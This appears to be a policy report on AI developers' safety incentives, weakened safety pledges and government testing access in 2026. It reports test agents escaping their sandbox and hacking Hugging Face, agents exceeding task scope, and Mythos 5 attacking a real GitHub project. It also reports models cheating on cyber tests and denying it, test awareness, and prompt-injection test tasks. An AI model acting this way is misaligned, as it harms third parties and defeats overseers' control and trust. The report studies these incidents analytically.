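The index grades what companies do, which is only loosely related to what they spend. Seven outside reviewers used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 to grade each company in up to six domains, depending on the reviewer's expertise. The Future of Life Institute then averaged the grades. The "current harms" domain includes performance on safety tests, privacy and past incidents. The "existential safety" domain covers preparations for future systems that might match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

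| Developer | Overall score and grade | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Eight of the companies also appeared in the previous edition, in winter 2025. Since then, four of their overall grades have fallen and one has risen. The organisers added two indicators and a reviewer between editions, so a small change in a grade may not reflect a change in conduct.

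The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company that tests carefully would do badly. The Future of Life Institute also could not verify the companies' claims. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last and had not returned the survey, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safeguards that suit them.

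Despite these weaknesses, the index offers a rough test of the externality. Seven of the nine companies got a worse grade for existential safety than for current harms, and none got a better one. We would expect this if developers focus more on harms that affect their own customers and lead to lawsuits against them. OpenAI, for example, faces lawsuits over users' suicides and has added tests of how its models handle long conversations about mental health and self-harm. But none of the companies ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people seriously harm others.

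The pattern fits the theory, but it would look much the same if the neglected work were simply harder. Nobody knows how to guarantee control over a system more capable than its makers, so the reviewers would probably have given low grades for existential safety even to a company that spent heavily on it. Trials with human participants are also slow.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks and the safeguards it requires at each level. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

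OpenAI attached conditions when it announced the change. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and would publicly admit the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts at the frontier. The reasoning is that one model's refusal prevents less harm once a criminal can get the same help from another. It still prevents some, because a regulator can deal with one careless supplier more easily than with two.

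Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the original 2023 policy's promise to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the safety procedures in place. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now commits to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so one company that adopted strong measures regardless of its competitors could make matters worse.

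Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to stop, though the changed passages do not name rivals as the reason.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only models with a risk score of "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards; possible adjustment if a rival is careless |
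| Anthropic | Pause or delay whenever safety procedures fall behind | Delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind | "Would put on hold" deployment or development | First "may involve" a hold, then no such commitment |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical level, "Do not release" at the high level | "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

Anthropic's wording comes closest to what the race models predict. The company still promises to wait while its lead is secure, but the promise lapses when competitors are close, which is when the temptation to rush is strongest. OpenAI's clause depends on whether a rival is careless rather than on how close that rival is.

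These clauses do not fit the simple example with two developers, in which a company that gains from skipping a test skips it whatever its rival does, and so has no use for a promise that depends on the rival. The clauses look more like the policies of Fudenberg and Koh's companies, which are willing to go slowly as long as the others do, although the same wording would also suit a company that never meant to stop. If they are policies of that kind, reliable information about rivals' conduct could be very useful.

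Competition may not explain all of the retreat. Companies gave up almost nothing by making the first promises, because no model was then close to the thresholds. As models improved, keeping the promises began to threaten real products, and even a company without rivals might have regretted making them. This could explain the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta as well as competition does. Rivalry is the more likely cause at OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies referred to competitors, though this may only show that they considered rivalry an acceptable reason to give publicly.

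The evidence that testing itself became shorter is weaker. When OpenAI published its new framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. The Financial Times had described testers who got days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI pointed to more efficient methods, including automated tests, which the new framework combines with in-depth reviews. Without knowing what the testers left out, an outsider cannot tell whether the shorter reviews provided less safety or the same safety in less time. Fortune (2025) also reported critics' complaint that tests for the spread of disinformation, once mandatory, had become voluntary under the framework.

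### The pauses and the shelved model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing unreleased models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Its agents got out, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to California's complaint, there were about 700 agents and the attack lasted two and a half days.

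The following month OpenAI delayed some of its own work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered two weeks of training for models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and stopped many projects related to cyber-attacks until they could meet a stricter security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at the company, as saying that work would stay stopped for as long as it took to meet the new requirements.

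After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, and it paused part of its training too. In September OpenAI announced a further pause. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, ITPro reported.

All this counts against a simple version of the race theory, in which no developer ever gives up time. OpenAI said that it was not reacting to the breach alone. It also suspected that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for cyber-attacks in OpenAI's own framework, which obliged it to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level, able with the right tools to find and exploit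 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It also described stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI had apparently kept a written promise with a valuable product at stake, although it was rewriting the framework at the same time.

It is harder to say how much the developers lost by pausing. Two weeks is short compared with the three months in the opening example, in which a company gets a worrying chemistry result. Anthropic was also holding back some of its work at the time, so each company gave the other less of a lead than if it had stopped alone. OpenAI probably lost more from the longer hold on its largest training run, but it has not said how much.

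The reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also limits what the decision can show about the theory. An agent that goes beyond its instructions endangers strangers, but it is also a bad product. A business that asks an agent to tidy a database does not want it to explore the rest of the network. Customers would reward a developer for fixing this fault even if they cared only about themselves, much as Tsoy's travel agencies reward accurate chatbots. A better test would be a model that pleased every customer while giving dangerous help to a few criminals.

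Anthropic came closer to that case with Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws across the major operating systems and browsers. Its abilities would have attracted buyers, yet the company kept it from the general public and released a successor with safeguards in June, before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic appears to have given up sales without a scandal forcing it to. But it may have acted from conviction or fear of liability, so this is weak evidence that buyers pay for caution.

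### Whether markets or scandal made developers pay

If markets reward safety, developers should be spending on it before anything goes wrong, and careful companies should be winning business from careless ones. If developers mainly respond to scandal, they should be taking expensive steps after public failures, and those steps should address what just failed. Apart from Mythos, the order of events in 2026 fits the scandal explanation better. The Future of Life Institute recorded the weakened promises in evidence collected up to early June. The breach came in July and the pauses in August and September, and much of the new spending went into monitoring and isolating agents.

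Direct evidence from customers is scarce. One large customer, the US Defense Department, is known to have penalised a safety restriction. Anthropic lost its contract with the department after refusing to let it use the model without limits. A military buyer has unusual needs, so this case is weak evidence of how banks or hospitals would respond. OpenAI's revenue kept growing after the breach, so customers probably did not leave in large numbers, but some may have moved part of their business to a rival they trusted more.

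Insurers rarely publish what they charge a particular developer, so outsiders would not see any increase in OpenAI's premiums. Investors' reactions are also difficult to observe. After an air crash, an economist can compare the airline's share price with the rest of the market to estimate what the accident cost its owners, but OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company has been preparing a public listing, which would make this kind of study possible after a future incident.

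The money already committed suggests how strong the pressure is to keep moving. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that put AI-related venture capital in California in 2026 at $366 billion. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, an average of more than $90 billion each, from investors who expect a return. Most of them must have decided before the breach or within weeks of it, so the figure reflects their appetite for growth rather than their reaction to the failure. A stock market listing could add to the pressure by bringing in shareholders who watch quarterly sales, though it would also oblige OpenAI to tell them about serious risks.

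Governments reacted more visibly than buyers. Fifteen US states demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California subpoenaed the company in October and sued it on 16 November. That week OpenAI named four outside assessors for its models, saying this also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

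In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the 80 incidents in the complaint are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

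OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His first point could support either side of the argument about competition. If every leading developer has lost control of agents, the cause may be a race that makes them all hurry, or a technical problem that none of them has solved. Some incidents may have a more ordinary cause, since ITPro traced "misconfigurations" behind cases at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single outside testing firm, Irregular.

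The suit could increase OpenAI's share of the harm, b in the two-developer example, by an amount that depends on the remedy. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Those remedies could cost far more than the fine, and losing profits would directly reduce the gain from moving fast.

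California, the state best placed to make AI developers pay for harm, also benefits financially from their growth. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment helped turn the state's budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

Scandal can make developers spend on safety, but only when people can see the failure. A break-in at a named company has a victim, a date and a trail of evidence. If a model would give a poisoner good advice, the press won't report it until somebody follows such advice, and perhaps not even then if nobody connects the crime to the model. Testers could find the weakness earlier if they have access to the model.

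## Getting access to models that belong to another country's companies

Britain has the world's best-funded government body for testing AI, according to Business Standard, but no major developer of its own. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company. UK AISI therefore works mostly on models owned by foreign companies, as do most other members of the Network. An institute can get access to a foreign company's model through the public product, an agreement with the developer, the developer's home government, or a legal requirement.

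### Four routes to a model

The table lists the routes from weakest to strongest, judged by how hard a reluctant developer would find it to refuse.

| Route | What the tester usually sees | Who can end it | What the developer gains | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The finished product, with safeguards on | The developer | A customer, and perhaps free reports of faults | A later test without safeguards finds much more |
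| Voluntary agreement | The model before release, often without safeguards; sometimes its reasoning and internal documents | The developer or its government | Expert testing, credibility and an argument against stricter laws | The institute gets the model late, or first hears of it at launch |
| Request through the home government | Whatever that government obtains or permits | The home government | Good relations with a government that regulates it and buys from it | Several companies from one country refuse at once |
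| Legal power | Whatever the law lists, possibly including the trained model itself | Parliament or the courts | The right to keep selling | The developer sends paperwork but keeps the product out of the country |

A tester who uses the public interface needs no special permission, but can start only after release and may not reach the model they want to test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions of one Anthropic model. Fable 5.2 is broadly available, while Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and goes to organisations that Anthropic approves. When Fable blocks a risky request about cyber-attacks or biology, Anthropic supplies an answer from an older model instead. A tester with an ordinary account would therefore measure the older model on the most dangerous questions. The public version is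 still the right one for testing safeguards, because most criminals would have to get past its safeguards.

If the developer agrees, an institute can test a model before release, and it can ask for the safeguards to be turned off to learn what someone could do after defeating them or stealing the model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI tested the model without the public version's cyber-attack safeguards. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The testers would have learned little about this ability from a version that refused to attack.

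Testers may also be able to read a model's internal reasoning, the text it produces before it acts. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, UK AISI found that the model kept attacking after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people, and that its reasoning often still treated them as simulated. Testers who saw only the attacks could not have known this, and a developer would fix this fault differently than if the model had missed the warning.

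A copy of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, would give a tester the most freedom. An institute could retrain the model to remove its refusals and study its inner workings without showing the developer its questions. But anyone who stole the copy would have the model, so a developer that keeps its weights private has good reason not to share them. Sharing documents is less risky, and a tester can learn from them how the developer trained the model and what its own staff found, which saves time when the launch is two weeks away.

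An institute also needs to know which version of a model it has received. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that tests models, received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released, so the test would overstate the released model's ability. Testing a weaker early version would make the released model look safer than it was.

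The US institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It also has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. These public descriptions include neither a minimum testing time nor a penalty for a company that stops sharing.

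A developer's own government can put more pressure on it than a foreign institute can, because that government buys the developer's products and can restrict its exports. A foreign institute that asks that government for help may therefore get access to a model the developer would otherwise have withheld. The same government can also stop a developer from sharing a model, in which case an agreement with the developer is of little use until the government changes its mind.

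A law would remove the developer's choice about whether to give access. The EU has some powers of this kind, but UK AISI has none, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to legislate to give it any. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced further protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

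In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. UK AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, but they lack the legal right of entry that the inspectorate's first four men had, and need a company's invitation to examine its models.

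Even a strong British law might not cover the most dangerous models. It could bind companies that sell in Britain, but a developer may offer such a model only to customers in its own country. If the US government also banned the model's export, the company could not obey both countries' laws.

### How UK AISI lost access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for reasons of national security, and Anthropic had to suspend access to both. British access had looked secure at the start of the month. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to the Mythos and Fable models before their release. A peer said in the same exchange that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

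The controls stopped Anthropic from releasing the models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. The US government lifted the controls by 30 June. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 more widely, but it restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved US organisations, as Kumari reports. The government had shown that it could cut off foreign users within hours, whatever they had agreed with the company.

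Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, though similar American bodies did get the model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

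Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, gave a narrower account in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1, that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. He added that his institute talked to Anthropic and other companies daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI shared its most capable model in the same weeks, so American companies in general were probably not turning away from foreign testers.

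On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold back their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security. Mint quotes a senior US official as calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

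LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but Mint says only that the company appears to have followed the request, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given UK AISI no explanation. After its experience in June, Anthropic might have limited the model to American organisations even without the request. The official's claim about "every" model is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had already finished with that model.

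The official said the White House wanted to review new models and make US systems secure before American partners received them. This reason has some merit, because if a model can find unknown flaws in common software, its first users can repair their own systems before others can attack them. Every extra organisation with access is also another place from which the model or its discoveries could leak.

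But the same reasoning gives Britain a claim to early access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the British government used frontier AI in two pilots to find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that its monitoring service cut the time to fix a weakness from 50 days to eight. A few weeks' warning would be enough to repair many flaws before a launch. If the American review ended a month before release, Britain would lose little by waiting for it to finish. If the review lasted until release day, attackers could get the model while British systems still had flaws that the Americans had repaired in their own.

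The British government said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. Narayan later called Britain's dependence on foreign technology a question of national security and democratic power.

### The reversal, and access since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change. He credited a gathering of developers hosted by King Charles with helping to secure it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The next day he confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

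Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. That figure probably measures how long the public knew about the policy, rather than how long UK AISI waited for any particular model. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. However, Mythos 5.1 is the only missing model acknowledged in de Zoete's letter, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access, as though Britain had never lost it.

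UK AISI seems to have had good access since then. Google let the institute examine Gemini, although it had said it would limit the model to vetted cyber-security experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November after UK AISI, METR and another outside tester, Frontier Design, had tested the underlying model. The institute has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, possibly after its release. The three developers that matter most to UK AISI are therefore all cooperating again.

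However, the institute still cannot insist on access, just as it could not in August. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Washington could repeat its request the next time a model alarms it, which is also when an independent test would be most useful.

The public interface helps least when a developer restricts who can use a model. UK AISI could test an ordinary Anthropic or OpenAI product as soon as it went on sale, but it could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, because the developer had restricted it to approved Americans. If developers restrict more of their most capable models, institutes will be able to test a smaller share of those models through the public interface.

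### The price of staying on good terms

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test models has a reason to soften its reports, even if it cares only about public safety. Suppose it has found a serious fault in a model, and publishing the finding would prevent 3 units of harm. It expects its future tests of the same company's models to prevent 20 units, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company will respond to publication by ending access. Publishing would then reduce the harm it expects to prevent through future tests by 4 units, more than the 3 that publishing would prevent, so by its own estimate it would do more good by toning the report down. A legal right to test the company's next model would remove this reason, because the company could not respond by ending access.

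The institute could instead warn the company privately. The company may then fix the fault, which would achieve much of the benefit without a quarrel. But customers, insurers and courts would not learn about the fault, so the company's rivals would face no new pressure to look for it in their own models. And if the company launched anyway, the institute would face its original choice again.

Developers can also choose among testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A company that wants an outside test to mention at launch might prefer the tester that asks for less time or writes gentler reports. This would push testers to lower their standards to win access, much as competition for customers pushes developers to cut testing.

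UK AISI has shown little sign of timidity so far. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the institute published results for five models on cyber tasks. All five had cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the news that its access was back, the institute published the findings on Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times) reports that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a public letter from UK AISI saying that current safety techniques had "significant limitations".

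Publishing a bad finding about one company's unreleased model against that company's wishes would take more courage than any of these cases did. The July results spread the embarrassment over five models, and the November letter criticised techniques used across the industry. Anthropic took part in the October review and published its own analysis the same day, so it had accepted the publicity. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish the institute for its July report, and its refusal covered every organisation outside the United States.

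Readers cannot see what an institute has left out of a report, so they would have to detect softened findings indirectly. The institute might complete tests but publish nothing, or publish its reports long after the model's launch. A tester with no access agreement to protect might find worse faults in the same model. An institute could make these signs easier to see by deciding before each test what it will publish and when. It could also keep a public list of its access requests, with the dates, the model version it received and any refusals.

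Such a list would also help members of Parliament, who cannot count on getting prompt answers by asking. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked to meet his institute in July and had received no confirmation until that week.

### Who tests first, and where

Washington's request was about the order of testing, which matters because the launch date limits the total time. Suppose a developer gives governments six weeks and two institutes each need four. If they start together, both finish with two weeks left to fix problems. If the second has to wait for the first, it gets two weeks and must drop half its work.

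When institutes test in sequence, fewer people handle the model while its discoveries are most dangerous, and the second institute can check whether the developer has fixed what the first one found. The US government could keep these advantages and still leave Britain enough time by limiting its own head start. If US agencies had the model alone for one week, UK AISI would have five weeks left. A head start without an end date can turn into a refusal, because the company may launch the model before the American review is over. A steady fall in the number of days the second institute gets would be the warning sign, even if officials still described its access as normal.

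A developer can also ease the US government's worry about leaks by letting foreign testers work in a secure room, on a model that stays on the developer's computers. The testers could send the model questions and read its answers, but not copy its weights. They would still learn about any software flaws the model found, so the government would have to trust them with that knowledge, as it already trusts British intelligence agencies with secrets.

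A developer that runs the secure room could record the institute's questions and train later models on them, which would spoil the test. The setting might also make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested. According to Help Net Security, that suspicion already appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An institute should treat it as a warning sign if a model behaves well in the room and worse on comparable tasks after release.

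The institute in the developer's country could also run tests on behalf of foreign institutes. For example, UK AISI would design a test, and the American institute would run it and send back the results, so no foreigner would need access to the model. This would address the US government's security concerns better than any other arrangement. But Britain would depend on the American institute, whose position is unsettled, to choose which tests to run and how much to report.

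According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham is opening UK AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries. A smaller member of the Network could then borrow British staff and methods, but it could not count on getting access to American models, because UK AISI would need the developer's consent, and perhaps the US government's, to share its access.

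A guest institute would see signs that the arrangement was failing if the host ran only some of the guest's tests, or returned a score without the supporting records. The guest could partly check the results by repeating the tests on the public version after release. If the two sets of results differed by more than the safeguards could explain, it would have good reason to ask for the full records.

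## Testing a model jointly so that the results can be compared

Two institutes can test the same model, make no mistakes and still report different scores. One may have given the model more time, or counted a half-finished attack as a failure where the other counted it as a success. The developer can then cite the better score. Since late 2024, members of the Network have run joint tests mainly to learn where such differences come from.

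### The exercises since 2024

In the first exercise, three institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their staff met weekly and recorded the choices they made while running three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably "saturated", meaning that strong models already scored too well for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. The members accepted this because they wanted to practise testing together rather than learn anything new about Llama.

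The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists six other participants. The United States did not take part, and it did not join the third exercise either, although the testers used the American institute's version of one benchmark.

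| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages | Practice in running a test together |
| February 2025 | All members except the US | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Best pass rate about 99% |
| July 2025, data leaks and fraud | Singapore (lead), Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Two models acting as agents, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Average pass rates of 46% and 23% |
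| July 2025, cyber-attacks | UK (lead), EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them | Two open-weight models acting as agents, on two benchmarks with 119 tasks | The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting |

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of leaks and fraud, in which each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The agent passed these if it did the task and ignored the instruction. The remaining tasks tested for carelessness. For example, a user might ask the agent to post some tweets, one of which contained a password.

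The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model passed between 14 and 35 percent. Even the best results were below those for the hardest category in the February exercise, in which the models only had to hold a conversation. The models and tasks had also changed, so this is only a rough sign that agents are harder to keep safe than chatbots. Safeguards worked slightly better in English overall, but not for every model or type of task.

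### How two teams arrive at different scores

Competent teams can diverge at every step of a joint test. The institutes choose a risk, agree on what result would matter, fix the model version and how they will prompt it, translate and run the tasks, grade the answers, reconcile their differences and write up the result.

Suppose two teams both test whether a model leaks data. One writes malicious requests, while the other writes ordinary tasks in which two recipients share a name. A model that refuses the malicious requests may still email the wrong person. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a joint test on leaks because agents in the 2025 exercise had struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. In the cyber tests, both models did much better on Intercode than on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles. A team using only one of these benchmarks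 would have judged the same models very differently depending on which it chose.

The teams then need to agree what result would matter. The French evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers to establish first whose decision the test will inform and what result would change it, according to the AI Security Institute. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. Two teams could draw opposite conclusions from these results if one asked whether the model can complete the attack at all and the other asked whether it does so reliably. The institutes published both figures, but fixing a threshold in advance would also have prevented either institute from later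 picking the figure that suited it.

The teams also need to test the same version of the model. UK AISI reported that in its tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts. It completed another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Teams can also get different versions of an open-weight model without noticing. A company that rents out access may compress the model to save money, which can make it weaker than the copy another team runs itself.

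Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Matching one setting may not be enough to make elicitation equal across models. In the cyber tests, Seah and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next words. Model E solved fewer tasks at higher temperatures, while Model F's results hardly changed. They suspect this was because they had run Model F, but not Model E, with two further settings that exclude unlikely words, so the same temperature allowed more randomness in Model E.

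Translation creates errors that can look like unsafe behaviour. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools from English into eight languages. The tools are pieces of code, so a translator who changes a name in the task but not in the matching tool can make the tool fail. An uncompleted harmless task counted as a failure, and a grader may not see that the translation caused it. Agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks even in English, so the low pass rates partly reflect a lack of ability.

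The teams' scores depend on how they count repeated attempts at a task. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others. If one team counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, it will report a much higher score than a team that averages all ten. Faults in the test also affect scores. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. A more capable model would probably have worked around these bugs.

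Many testers use a second model to grade the answers, because people are slow and expensive. In the 2025 exercise, two such judges disagreed with human graders on 23 and 28 percent of the tasks on average. For example, when an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask the user a question, people failed it for having started, but some judges passed it because it had not finished. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the score can be off by less than the rate of disagreement. But in most languages the judges were more lenient than people, which raises the score. People also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name.

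To reconcile their scores, the teams should first check whether chance explains the gap. If a model passes 46 percent of 156 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of all those it might face, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. For a larger gap, they can grade each other's records. Suppose one team reports a pass rate of 40 percent and the other 55 percent. If the first team grades the second team's records and gets 48 percent, then 7 points of the gap come from grading and 8 from how the teams ran the test. The teams can then change one setting at a time to find what caused the other 8 points. In the 2025 exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English tasks, and the cyber teams ran the same basic test before each varied something different.

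Even the write-up can introduce a difference. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse as the temperature rose, but UK AISI, in its summary of the same exercise, reports this of Model F. Both accounts use the same label for the model that gave up early, so one of them has probably swapped the labels in the passage on temperature. An outsider cannot find out which by repeating the test, because the models are anonymous.

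### Joint tests of unreleased models

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. That year they jointly tested two models before release, and published the results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The developers could have used the findings before launch, but customers had to wait for the reports, which came out about four weeks after Claude's launch and two weeks after o1's.

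By late October 2026, UK AISI had listed no further joint report on an unreleased model among its publications. It had tested several such models itself, including an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The two institutes may have continued joint tests without publishing the results, especially as the American one had stopped releasing much of its research. They did continue to work together on methods, and wrote a joint paper on analysing records of agent tests.

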